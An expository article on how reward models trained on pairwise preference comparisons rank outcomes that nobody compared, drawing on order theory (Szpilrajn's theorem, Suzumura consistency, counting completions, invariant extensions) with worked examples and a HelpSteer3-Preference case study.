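# Extending reward models fit on restricted comparisons to complete, consistent preference orders

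## Ranking everything from comparisons of some things

A reward model is a function that gives each outcome a number. An outcome is anything people can rank, such as a language model's response to a prompt, a robot's path through a room, or a state of the world. Developers fit the function to people's comparisons of pairs of outcomes, then use its numbers to train another system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training conversational assistants, a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

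People compare far fewer outcomes than the reward model scores. An annotator might say which of two summaries is better and which of two programs is better, but not how the summaries rank against the programs. The reward model gives all four a numerical score, so it ranks the summaries against the programs too. How far the original comparisons support such a ranking is partly a question about orders, which mathematicians studied long before machine learning. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any consistent ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared can be extended to one that ranks every pair, and economists later adapted the result to preferences that allow ties.

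### What a comparison dataset contains

The usual dataset is a list of triples, each with a prompt, a response that annotators preferred and a response that they rejected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset in enough detail to show which comparisons are included. Each of its 40,476 samples has a prompt, often with several earlier turns of conversation, and responses from two different language models. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, and the guidelines told annotators who saw a tie to lean towards the shorter response, so some recorded preferences may have started as ties. For each pair, the team averaged the three ratings that agreed most and rounded the result. They excluded pairs that came out at zero from reward model training.

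Both responses in a sample answer the same prompt, so the dataset contains no comparisons between responses to different prompts. If all the responses are distinct, the samples contain 80,952 outcomes. These form about 3.3 billion pairs, of which the annotators judged roughly one in 81,000.

The dataset also leaves out whole tasks. Annotators had instructions to flag and skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, requests for unsafe content (even inside a novel), prompts that call for more than 2,000 words, and questions about events after July 2024. Outside the coding part of the dataset, they also skipped anything with non-trivial code. After the judging, the team removed every sample that any annotator had marked as having no valid response, and every sample where even the three closest judgments lay more than two points apart. These filters are sensible if the aim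 is clean data, and they help to explain the high agreement that Wang and colleagues report (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which covers only the pairs that were kept. But they also leave the reward model with no comparisons for many of the outcomes that people find hard to judge.

The same-prompt rule is a convention that the mathematics of reward modelling does not require, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), annotators compared instruction–response pairs whose instructions differed, and they sometimes preferred a response that had been rejected for its own instruction to one that had been chosen for another. This is consistent with the same-prompt labels, since the second-best answer to an easy question may well be better than the best available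 answer to a hard one. But "chosen" and "rejected" are relative to a prompt, so these labels alone do not rank responses across prompts.

### Six outcomes and the vocabulary of orders

For example, let a, b and c be three summaries of one article, and p, q and r three programs for one task. An annotator compares a with b, b with c, p with q, and q with r, and reports a ≻ b ≻ c and p ≻ q ≻ r, where ≻ means "strictly better than". The annotator never compares a summary with a program. The six outcomes form fifteen pairs. The annotator judges four of them directly, and two more follow from chains of those judgments (a over c, p over r). The other nine, each pairing a summary with a program, remain unranked.

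A relation on a set of outcomes is a collection of ordered pairs. It contains (x, y) when x is at least as good as y, written x ≽ y. For example, the annotator's observed relation contains (a, b) but neither (a, p) nor (p, a). The strict part of a relation contains the pairs where x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, written x ≻ y, as with a and b. When both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold, x and y tie, written x ∼ y.

A preorder is a relation that is reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive (x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z). Adding a ≽ c, p ≽ r and the six comparisons of an outcome with itself turns the annotator's four judgments into a preorder. A preorder may leave pairs unranked, and this one leaves nine. A complete order (economists also say weak order or total preorder) is a preorder that ranks every pair, with ties allowed, such as a ≻ p ≻ b ∼ q ≻ c ≻ r.

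An extension of a relation is a larger relation that keeps every comparison and keeps the strict ones strict. Adding c ≽ p to the annotator's judgments gives an extension, but adding b ≽ a does not, because it turns the strict preference a ≻ b into a tie. A completion is an extension that is a complete order. One completion of the example is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ p ≻ q ≻ r, with every summary above every program, and another is p ≻ q ≻ r ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c.

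A utility function represents a complete order by assigning numbers so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. The order a ≻ p ≻ b ∼ q ≻ c ≻ r has a utility function with the values 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1. The squares of those values represent it equally well, since only their order matters. A preorder with unranked pairs has no utility function in this sense, because any two real numbers can be compared. A single function can still respect the strict judgments, with u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y, but it also ranks the pairs the preorder leaves unranked.

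### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is a function of this last sort, and most developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rate sports teams. Write r(x) for the reward of outcome x (r without brackets remains the third program). The model assumes that x beats y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

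where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each outcome an even chance. A lead of one point gives the higher outcome about a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95 percent.

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the larger sum, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Real annotation is messier, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the formula as a tractable approximation, without claiming that human values are literally a single number.

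Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For n comparisons, each with a chosen outcome x⁺ and a rejected outcome x⁻, it minimises the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)).

A pair with equal rewards contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. The contribution is about 0.13 if the chosen outcome's reward is two points higher than the other's, and about 2.13 if it is two points lower. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only differences between rewards matter, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss.

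With enough comparisons, a statistician could treat every outcome's reward as a separate unknown. Sun and colleagues contrast a public chatbot contest with a typical reward dataset. The contest had 130 chatbots and over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each chatbot. A typical reward dataset has N outcomes and N/2 comparisons, so each outcome appears once. The comparisons therefore can't be chained together, and transitivity adds nothing to what the annotators said. The six-outcome example is easier in this respect. New responses from a language model don't appear in any comparison.

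Developers therefore compute the reward from features of the outcome. In the common design that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, a language model processes the prompt and response together. Its internal state at the last token is a vector φ(x) that represents the outcome, and a linear layer turns this vector into one number, r(x) = w·φ(x) + b. Training adjusts w, b and usually the language model itself. The same calculation runs on any text, so the reward model can rank a summary against a program. The comparisons constrain that ranking only through the features and weights that the outcomes share.

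Any real-valued function r of outcomes induces a complete order in which x ≽ y whenever r(x) ≥ r(y). The order is complete because any two real numbers can be compared, and transitive because ≥ is. This is true even of a reward model with random weights before any training, or one trained on contradictory data. Suppose one annotator reports a ≻ b, a second b ≻ c and a third c ≻ a. If each outcome's reward can be set independently, the loss is smallest when all three rewards are equal. The fitted order is then a three-way tie, which is consistent but preserves none of the judgments. The completeness and transitivity of a reward model's order are therefore no evidence that the order is right.

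### Existence, uniqueness and correctness

The observed relation in the six-outcome example has at least two completions, both shown above. If the annotator had also reported c ≻ a, it would have none, because no complete order can place a above b, b above c and c above a. The extension theorems of order theory generalize this into an exact condition for when an observed relation has a completion.

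The completion is not unique here. The annotator's judgments fit an order with all the summaries on top, an order with all the programs on top, and many mixtures. How many of the nine open pairs one more judgment would settle depends on which pair it compares. The judgment c ≻ p would settle all nine, since the worst summary would then beat the best program, while a ≻ r would settle only its own pair.

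The learned reward is correct if it picks the ranking that the annotator would endorse. Suppose that the annotator would take any of the programs over any of the summaries. One reward model gives a, b, c, p, q, r the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and another gives them 2, 1, 0, 5, 4, 3. Each of the four observed pairs has a gap of one point in both models, so their training losses are identical (about 0.31). The first model is wrong about all nine open pairs, and further training on the same four comparisons would not reveal these errors.

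de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. A person can communicate values about only some outcomes, and a learner that matches the person perfectly on those outcomes is still free to assign any value to the others. His example is a scorpion in the bedroom, which he would very much like to avoid, although he has never had occasion to show it. He thinks the problem is solvable because values hang together. Anyone who knows that a stranger cares about health and bodily integrity can infer the stranger's view of scorpions. The argument is plausible for outcomes that matter mainly as means to something else, but the inference relies on knowledge of what causes what, and an order on outcomes contains no such knowledge. Consistency with the observed comparisons is compatible with a fondness for scorpions.

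It is also unclear which ranking counts as the person's own. de Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they do so only because they falsely believe smoking is harmless. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) defines the target as the evaluation a person would apply after processing all the relevant information, and treats the collected labels as measurements of that target, filtered by what the person attended to. The labels can differ from the target even on pairs that annotators compared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a labeller who rewards a confident but false answer. An annotator with this habit could compare all fifteen pairs in the example without creating a cycle, in which case the completion would exist and be unique but would still be wrong.

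This matters in practice because developers use the rankings across prompts. To filter training data, they may pool the responses to many prompts and keep those with the highest scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how well accuracy within prompts predicts the quality of such a selection. They trained matched versions of a small language model as reward models on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned both the average rating of each prompt's responses and the differences between them, and another learned only the differences. On 1,123 held-out prompts, the differences-only version ordered responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1 against 75.3 percent of pairs). But when each version selected the top 30 percent of the pool, the responses kept by the differences-only version had an average rating 0.118 points lower, and their average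 was lower in all five training runs. The effect is modest, and the experiment trained on ratings, whereas most reward models are trained on comparisons. Even so, a developer who had chosen between the two versions by their accuracy within prompts would have picked the worse one for filtering the pool.

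## When a partial ranking can be completed, and in how many ways

The annotator in the six-outcome example left nine pairs unranked, and two very different completions fit the judgments equally well. A different set of judgments might have had no completion. Three theorems from order theory determine when a completion exists.

A partial order is a preorder in which no two different outcomes tie, and a strict ordering (also called a linear order) is a complete order without ties. Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that every partial order extends to a strict ordering, however large the set of outcomes. Kenneth Arrow and Bengt Hansson extended this result to rankings that allow ties, showing that every preorder has a completion.

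Both results assume transitivity, which raw comparisons usually lack. An annotator who reports a ≻ b and b ≻ c may never have compared a and c. In 1976 Kotaro Suzumura showed that a relation, transitive or not, has a completion if and only if it has no cycle x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₖ ≽ x₁ that contains a strict comparison. Economists call this property Suzumura consistency. As Bossert (2018) explains in *Suzumura-consistent relations*, it is weaker than transitivity, which is sufficient for a completion to exist but not necessary.

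### Three outcomes, five relations

Suzumura consistency is easy to confuse with acyclicity, which rules out only cycles made up entirely of strict comparisons. The small examples below show the difference. In each row, every outcome also ties with itself.

| Comparisons among a, b and c | Transitive | Acyclic | Suzumura consistent | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
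| a ≻ b, b ≻ c | no | yes | yes | 1 (a ≻ b ≻ c) |
| a ∼ b, b ∼ c | no | yes | yes | 1 (a ∼ b ∼ c) |
| a ∼ b, b ∼ c, a ≻ c | no | yes | no | none |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a | no | no | no | none |

Sensible annotators can report preferences that no complete, consistent order preserves, such as a ∼ b, b ∼ c, a ≻ c. Suppose a is slightly better than b and b is slightly better than c, but the annotator can't see differences that small. The annotator reports two ties, then notices the larger difference between a and c. No cycle here is entirely strict, but c ≽ b ≽ a ≻ c is a cycle with one strict comparison. A complete, consistent order that respects both ties must also tie a with c, which contradicts a ≻ c.

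In a dataset without ties, every comparison is strict, so acyclicity and Suzumura consistency coincide. But forbidding ties doesn't prevent cycles. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, for example, favour the shorter response in a tie. If c is the shortest of the three responses and a the longest, this rule turns the two ties into b ≻ a and c ≻ b, which form a strict cycle with a ≻ c.

Each prompt in that dataset comes with only two responses, so such a cycle can't occur. The same is true of any dataset where each outcome appears in exactly one comparison. A completion always exists for these datasets, so its existence is no evidence that the annotators were coherent.

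### Why strict comparisons must stay strict

Alcantud (2008), in *Conditional ordering extensions*, also requires an extension to keep strict comparisons strict. Without this requirement, every set of comparisons would have a completion. Universal indifference, in which every outcome ties with every other, would always qualify because it is complete and transitive and contains x ≽ y for every x and y. It would even complete the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a, although it discards all three strict preferences. This three-way tie is also the best fit to the cycle under the Bradley–Terry loss.

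The definition also affects how developers should record weak judgments. If a relation contains (x, y) but not (y, x), it ranks x strictly above y. When an annotator reports only that x is at least as good as y, storing that judgment as the single pair (x, y) therefore records a strict preference, even though the annotator left a tie possible. The formalism cannot store "at least as good, and perhaps equal" for one pair.

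### Adding one pair and restoring transitivity

The proofs depend on one step, which puts x above y in a preorder ≽ that leaves them unranked. The step adds every pair (u, v) with u ≽ x and y ≽ v. Adding (x, y) alone may break transitivity, which requires each such u to be above each such v once x is above y. To put b above q in the six-outcome example, the step adds (b, q), (b, r), (a, q) and (a, r), because a ≽ b and q ≽ r.

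The enlarged relation is transitive. Suppose the step added (u, v), and v ≽ w held already. Then y ≽ v ≽ w, so the step added (u, w) as well. The argument is the same when the old comparison comes before the new one. The step can't have added both (u, v) and (v, w), because that would require y ≽ v and v ≽ x, and hence y ≽ x, but x and y were unranked.

The step also keeps strict comparisons strict. Suppose s ≻ t held before, and the step added (t, s). Then t ≽ x and y ≽ s, so y ≽ s ≽ t ≽ x, which again gives y ≽ x. A similar chain shows that none of the added pairs is a tie.

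In *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, Zeller and Stevens (2025) write out the whole argument in Isabelle, a program that checks every line of a proof. Their proof file, *Theory Szpilrajn*, includes the one-pair step as a lemma, the Arrow–Hansson version for preorders, and both directions of Suzumura's theorem. They also prove that every preorder has a completion that adds no ties, which is slightly stronger than proving that a completion exists.

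On a finite set, repeating the step completes the ranking. Each round ranks at least one more pair, so the six-outcome example needs at most nine rounds.

If the set is infinite, such as all the paths a robot could take through a room, ranking the unranked pairs one at a time may never finish. The proof then uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. A chain in a partially ordered collection is a subcollection whose members are all ranked against each other. If every chain has an upper bound in the collection, the lemma guarantees that the collection has a maximal member, meaning one with nothing above it.

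In this proof, the collection consists of the preorders that extend the original one, ordered by extension. The union of a chain of extensions is an upper bound for the chain. It is transitive because if x ≽ y comes from one extension and y ≽ z from another, the larger of the two contains both comparisons and therefore x ≽ z. It also keeps every strict comparison, since a reversal would have to come from some extension in the chain, and no extension contains one. So a maximal extension exists. It must be complete, because otherwise the one-pair step would enlarge it.

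This argument doesn't construct the completion, which matters in a case from welfare economics that Alcantud describes. Economists wanted to rank infinite streams of well-being, with one number for each generation. They required that raising one generation's level without lowering any other's be an improvement, and that swapping the levels of finitely many generations make no difference. These requirements define a preorder, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson used Szpilrajn's theorem in 1980 to show that it has a completion. William Zame showed in 2007 that no such completion has an explicit description.

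Consumer choice theory has a related limit. De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, use the Arrow–Hansson theorem to build a utility function that fits a possibly infinite record of which goods a consumer bought at which prices. The purchases determine neither that function nor the ranking it represents. Reward models for text have the same lack of uniqueness, although they avoid the infinite case because there are only finitely many texts up to any given length.

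To prove Suzumura's theorem, we take the transitive closure of a Suzumura consistent relation, adding every ranking that follows by a chain and every comparison of an outcome with itself. This gives a preorder. Strict comparisons stay strict, because if the data had x ≻ y and the closure had y ≽ x, the chain from y to x would form a forbidden cycle with x ≻ y. The Arrow–Hansson theorem then completes the preorder. Conversely, suppose the data contain a cycle x₁ ≽ … ≽ xₖ ≻ x₁. Any completion would have x₁ ≽ xₖ by transitivity and xₖ ≻ x₁ because it keeps strict comparisons strict. These contradict each other, so no completion exists.

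### A test for finite data

For a finite dataset, a computer can decide whether a completion exists and produce one if it does. The comparisons form a graph in which each outcome is a node and each comparison x ≽ y is an arrow from x to y. A tie gives an arrow in each direction.

1. Find the strongly connected components. These are the largest groups in which arrows lead from every member to every other, directly or through intermediate nodes. An outcome that lies on no cycle with other outcomes forms a component of its own.
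2. Reject the data if some strict comparison x ≻ y has both outcomes in the same component. Arrows lead from y back to x, so x ≻ y lies on a cycle.
3. Otherwise, tie the outcomes within each component and sort the components topologically: repeatedly pick a component that no remaining component has an arrow to, put it next in the ranking, and remove it.

The sort can always continue because at least one remaining component has no incoming arrow. If they all had one, following arrows backwards would eventually lead to the same component twice, and all the components on that loop would be a single component. Standard methods find the components and sort them in time proportional to the number of outcomes plus the number of comparisons.

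Suppose annotators report s ∼ t, t ∼ u, u ≻ v and w ≻ v. The components are {s, t, u}, {v} and {w}, and both strict comparisons run between components. The sort can start with {s, t, u}, which gives s ∼ t ∼ u ≻ w ≻ v, or with {w}, which gives w ≻ s ∼ t ∼ u ≻ v. If someone adds v ∼ s, v joins the component {s, t, u}. The strict comparison u ≻ v then lies within that component, so the data can no longer be completed. The conflicting judgments all lie within one component, so a failed test also shows where the conflict is.

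### What all the completions have in common

In that example, the sort could begin with either of two components, so the data did not determine how w ranks against s, t and u. The same is true of every pair that no chain of comparisons ranks. *Partially Ordered Sets* (Dushnik and Miller, 1941) builds on Szpilrajn's theorem to show that every partial order is the intersection of the strict orderings that extend it, meaning that x is above y in the partial order exactly when x is above y in all of those orderings. Alcantud credits David Donaldson and John Weymark (1998) with the corresponding result that a preorder is the intersection of its completions.

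The proof applies the one-pair step twice, each time to the original preorder. If that preorder leaves x and y unranked, one application puts x above y and the other puts y above x. Completing each result gives two completions of the original that disagree about x and y.

A forced ranking is a ranking of an uncompared pair on which all admissible completions agree. If every completion is admissible, the forced rankings are exactly those that follow from chains of existing comparisons. In the six-outcome example, these are only a over c and p over r. Forcing more rankings requires a condition beyond consistency, for instance that the order be invariant or linear.

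Dushnik and Miller define the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of strict orderings whose intersection is that partial order. The six-outcome example has dimension two, because two of its completions, one with all the summaries on top and one with all the programs on top, agree only on the six pairs that the judgments settle.

The same construction works for any number of prompts if the judgments rank the responses to each prompt strictly. The first ranking takes the prompts in some order, places all responses to an earlier prompt above all responses to a later one, and keeps the annotators' ranking within each prompt. The second does the same with the prompts in reverse order. Both rankings reproduce every judgment in the dataset, but they order every pair of responses to different prompts in opposite ways.

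*Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (Andrikopoulos, 2017) restates a lemma, proved by Arrow, that covers many pairs at once. If a preorder leaves a set of outcomes mutually unranked, then for any complete order on that set, some completion of the preorder agrees with that order. The comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference leave the preferred responses, one from each sample, mutually unranked, assuming again that all the responses are distinct. Every possible ranking of these preferred responses therefore belongs to some completion, including the exact reverse of the ranking that the annotators would have given.

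### Counting the completions

A strict ordering that keeps a ≻ b ≻ c and p ≻ q ≻ r depends only on which three of the six places go to summaries. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose them, so the six-outcome example has 20 strict completions. If summaries may also tie with programs, there are 63 completions.

Gupta (2026), in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, counts strict orderings with a recurrence that also works by hand. Fill the ranking from the top, and let N(i, j) be the number of ways to place the first i summaries and the first j programs. The outcome placed last was either a summary or a program, so

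N(i, j) = N(i − 1, j) + N(i, j − 1),

with N(0, 0) = 1 and terms with a negative index equal to zero. This gives N(3, 3) = 20. An extra judgment makes some entries zero. If b ≻ q, nobody can place two programs before placing two summaries, and the counts become:

| | 0 programs | 1 program | 2 programs | 3 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 summaries | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 summary | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
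| 2 summaries | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 summaries | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Ten strict orderings remain. This count also follows from symmetry, since swapping the summaries with the programs turns each ordering with b above q into one with q above b. With ties allowed, 27 completions have b ≻ q, 27 have q ≻ b, and 9 have b ∼ q.

By the one-pair step, the judgment b ≻ q also forces a ≻ q, a ≻ r and b ≻ r, so it settles four of the nine open pairs. The three summaries remain unranked against p, and c remains unranked against q and r.

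A typical reward dataset does much less to narrow down the ordering. Each comparison between two otherwise uncompared responses halves the number of possible strict orderings, because swapping the two responses turns each ordering that agrees with the comparison into one that doesn't, and vice versa. If all 80,952 responses in HelpSteer3-Preference are distinct and every compared pair has a strict winner, 80,952!/2^40,476 strict orderings remain. That number has about 350,000 digits, compared with about 362,000 without any comparisons.

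### Imposing several comparisons at once

Any single open pair can be ordered either way, but ordering one pair can determine the order of another. In the six-outcome example, some completions have b ≻ p and others have q ≻ a. None has both, because that would create the cycle b ≻ p ≻ q ≻ a ≻ b.

Alcantud shows when a preorder has a completion that satisfies a finite list of additional strict comparisons w₁ ≻ l₁, …, wₙ ≻ lₙ, where wᵢ is the intended winner and lᵢ the loser. We draw an arrow from comparison i to comparison j whenever the preorder already has lᵢ ≽ wⱼ. Such a completion exists if and only if the arrows form no cycle, counting an arrow from a comparison to itself as a cycle.

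The condition is necessary because a cycle of arrows gives a chain such as w₁ ≻ l₁ ≽ w₂ ≻ l₂ ≽ w₁, which puts w₁ strictly above itself. To prove it is sufficient, Alcantud adds the comparisons one at a time, using the one-pair step, and shows that no addition creates a cycle among the arrows. Szpilrajn's theorem then extends the resulting ranking to a complete one.

His example has two numerical criteria. Suppose someone scores responses on accuracy and brevity, and the only agreed rule is that a response scoring at least as high as another on both criteria is at least as good overall. Let the (accuracy, brevity) scores be A = (1, ½), B = (0, 1), C = (0, 2) and D = (½, ½). The rule leaves A and B unranked. A weighted score of accuracy plus four times brevity gives B 4 points and A 3, so B ≻ A is possible. Four times accuracy plus brevity gives D 2.5 points and C 2, so D ≻ C is also possible.

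Suppose an option that is at least as good as another on both criteria must rank at least as high. Then no complete order, whether or not it comes from weights, can rank B above A and D above C. A is at least as good as D on both criteria, and C is at least as good as B, so the order would have to satisfy B ≻ A ≽ D ≻ C ≽ B, which ranks B above itself.

Alcantud also proves a longer condition for lists that include ties. Ties can conflict in much the same way. In the six-outcome example, some completions have a ∼ q and some have b ∼ p, but none has both, because p ≻ q ∼ a ≻ b ∼ p is a cycle.

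Filling the gaps in a dataset by asking about open pairs separately can create conflicts. Two annotators might each answer one question in a way that fits the existing data, but their answers together could leave the data without a completion. On a finite set, the component test will find the conflict. For a list of n strict comparisons, Alcantud's condition requires at most n² lookups in the existing preorder, however many outcomes there are, and it also applies to infinite sets.

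### How far one more question can cut the count

Some questions rule out many more orderings than others. For each open pair in the six-outcome example, the next table shows how many of the 20 strict orderings put the summary above the program.

| | above p | above q | above r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| b | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| c | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Asking about a and r could leave 19 orderings, while asking about a and p, b and q, or c and r leaves ten whatever the answer. Of these last three questions, the one about b and q settles four pairs, and the other two settle three each. Once b ≻ q is known, no question splits the remaining ten orderings evenly. The best questions compare b with p or c with q, and either one splits the orderings four to six.

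Determining the complete ranking takes at least five yes-or-no questions in the worst case, since four can distinguish at most 16 orderings. Five are enough if we compare the best remaining summary with the best remaining program each time and put the winner next in the ranking.

These counts don't measure how likely the annotator is to hold a view. The figure of 19 in 20 for a over r depends only on the positions of a and r in their own lists. The annotator from the previous section who prefers any program to any summary has the one ordering in which r ranks above a.

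Ranking each open pair the way most of the orderings do can produce an inconsistent ranking. Peter Fishburn showed in 1974 that these majorities can form a cycle, with x above y in most orderings, y above z in most, and z above x in most. Gupta found such cycles in 478,632,938 of the roughly 1.34 trillion different partial orders on fourteen elements, or about 3.6 in every 10,000.

According to the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, every finite partial order that leaves some pair unranked has two elements x and y such that x is above y in at least a third and at most two thirds of the strict orderings consistent with it. Sergey Kislitsyn posed the conjecture in 1968 and Michael Fredman did so independently in 1975, and it is still open. If it is true, there is always a pair whose comparison eliminates at least a third of the remaining orderings, whatever the answer.

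No larger fraction would work in general. If the only judgment about a, b and c is a ≻ b, there are three possible strict orderings, with c at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Comparing c with either a or b splits these orderings one to two.

Mathematicians have proved weaker guarantees. Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks showed in 1984 that some question always eliminates at least 3/11 of the orderings, or about 27.3 percent. Graham Brightwell, Stefan Felsner and William Trotter raised this to (5 − √5)/10, about 27.6 percent, in 1995. *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (Aires, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which still treats the conjecture as open, explains why the bound then stayed there for three decades.

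The 1995 bound also holds for certain infinite partial orders, with a limit in place of a count, and one of them meets it exactly. Its elements form a line that is endless in both directions, and each is unranked only against its two immediate neighbours. In a long finite stretch of this line, an unranked pair near the middle splits the orderings close to 27.6 to 72.4, but one at the end splits them about 38 to 62. The infinite line has no end pairs, so no proof that also covers the infinite case can improve on 27.6 percent.

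Aires and colleagues get past this with an argument that depends on finiteness, but the gain is tiny. Their explicit improvement is about 2 × 10⁻²³ when each element is unranked against at most seven others, the smallest such limit for which the full conjecture isn't known.

The conjecture is proven in the cases closest to reward data. Nathan Linial proved it in 1984 for partial orders of width two, where the width is the largest number of mutually unranked elements. These include the six-outcome example and any other pair of sorted lists. Gupta confirmed it by computation for every partial order with up to fourteen elements.

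In the preprint *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture*, Aires (2026) proves that as the width of a partial ranking grows, the best next comparison comes arbitrarily close to splitting the possible complete orderings in half. Datasets with many prompts have very large width, but the theorem isn't needed when they consist of separate pairs. If two prompts each have one preferred and one rejected response, comparing the two preferred responses splits the orderings exactly in half by symmetry.

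Even with the best questions, a yes-or-no answer eliminates at most half of the remaining orderings in the worst case, so fixing a single strict ordering of the responses in HelpSteer3-Preference would take at least 1.16 million further comparisons, about 29 times as many as the dataset contains. Finding the best question is also hard in general, because it depends on counting orderings. Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that this counting problem is #P-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

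## Completions that must respect invariance or linearity

The four judgments in the six-outcome example have 63 completions if any complete order is allowed. Now suppose the order must stay the same when each summary trades places with the program of the same rank (a with p, b with q, c with r). The swap would turn a ≻ p into p ≻ a, so a and p must tie, as must b and q, and c and r. This leaves only one completion, a ∼ p ≻ b ∼ q ≻ c ∼ r. If the annotator also reports a ≻ p, the judgments still have completions, but none stays the same under the swap.

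The requirement therefore ranks nine pairs that nobody compared. It does so by excluding orders that somebody might hold, including that of an annotator who prefers any program to any summary.

### Invariance under a family of transformations

Caradonna and Chambers (2023), in *A Note on Invariant Extensions of Preorders*, study requirements of this kind in general. A transformation ω takes each outcome x to an outcome ω(x). It might postpone a reward by a day or double every quantity in a shopping basket. A relation is coherent under a family M of transformations if, for every ω in M and all outcomes x and y,

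x ≽ y implies ω(x) ≽ ω(y), and x ≻ y implies ω(x) ≻ ω(y).

In a complete order, the converse also holds. If ω(x) ≽ ω(y) but not x ≽ y, then y ≻ x by completeness, so coherence would give ω(y) ≻ ω(x), a contradiction. An invariant completion is a completion coherent under M. We can assume that M is closed under composition, because a relation coherent under two transformations is also coherent under one followed by the other.

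Many standard assumptions in economics have this form. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2025) lists about a dozen, including indifference to scale in consumer theory, constant absolute risk aversion (adding the same sum to every payoff changes no ranking) and several versions of stationarity, which concerns delay. For reward models, one requirement of this form is that rewording two responses in the same way should not reverse their ranking.

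The main theorem of the 2023 note covers families that commute, meaning that ω(ω′(x)) = ω′(ω(x)) for any two members. Delays commute, since waiting a day and then a week is the same as waiting a week and then a day. For a commuting family, every coherent relation that is Suzumura consistent has an invariant completion. (Caradonna and Chambers write "acyclic" for Suzumura consistency.)

Raw data are rarely coherent, because they record a few comparisons but not their transformed copies. The 2025 paper turns the theorem into a test that adds these copies to the data by applying every transformation in M to every observed comparison. If the transformations in M commute, an invariant completion exists if and only if the enlarged relation has no cycle containing a strict comparison.

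Their example has two prizes, a pair of socks and a bottle of wine, delivered some number of days from now. A consumer reports

(wine, 0) ≻ (socks, 0), (socks, 1) ≻ (wine, 2) and (socks, 2) ≻ (wine, 1).

These comparisons involve six different outcomes, so they contain no cycle and have many completions. But suppose that delaying both rewards equally must not change their ranking. The first comparison then gives (wine, 1) ≻ (socks, 1) and (wine, 2) ≻ (socks, 2), which close the cycle

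(wine, 1) ≻ (socks, 1) ≻ (wine, 2) ≻ (socks, 2) ≻ (wine, 1).

The proof of the theorem resembles that of Szpilrajn's theorem, except that ranking an open pair now forces other rankings too. Putting x above y also puts ω(x) above ω(y) for every ω in M, and any of these extra comparisons, which Caradonna and Chambers call knock-on effects, might close a cycle. Caradonna and Chambers therefore have to show that at least one of the three options (x above y, y above x, or a tie) creates no cycle.

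Suppose that placing x above y is unsafe. In the resulting cycle, old comparisons lead from transformed copies of y to transformed copies of x, and the transformations cancel out over the whole cycle. If placing y above x is also unsafe, old comparisons in a second cycle lead from copies of x to copies of y, again with no net transformation. Because the transformations commute, only the number of times each one occurs matters, so links from the two cycles can alternate in any order. Enough alternations return to the starting point using old comparisons alone. If a tie is also unsafe, its cycle contains a strict old comparison that can be inserted into this loop. The original relation would then contain a forbidden cycle, contrary to the assumption. Zorn's lemma completes the argument as before.

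### A ranking that neither rule gives alone

The fourth example in the 2023 note shows that invariance can force rankings beyond those that follow by chaining together the original comparisons and their transformed copies.

Let the days run over all the integers, past and future, and suppose that a person prefers socks on any day to wine a day later and also to wine a day earlier:

(socks, t) ≻ (wine, t + 1) and (socks, t) ≻ (wine, t − 1) for every day t.

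The relation is coherent under delay. It is also transitive once each outcome ties with itself, because wine never ranks above anything else, so no two comparisons chain. Socks and wine on the same day remain unranked, because transitivity adds no comparisons and shifting the existing ones only produces more pairs that lie one day apart.

Now suppose that some invariant completion had (wine, 0) ≽ (socks, 0). Delaying both by a day gives (wine, 1) ≽ (socks, 1), and so

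(wine, 0) ≽ (socks, 0) ≻ (wine, 1) ≽ (socks, 1) ≻ (wine, 0),

which is impossible. Every invariant completion therefore has (socks, 0) ≻ (wine, 0). Such completions do exist, for instance the one that puts socks on any day above wine on any day. The argument works by supposing the opposite ranking and following its knock-on effects, a step that has no counterpart in the transitive closure.

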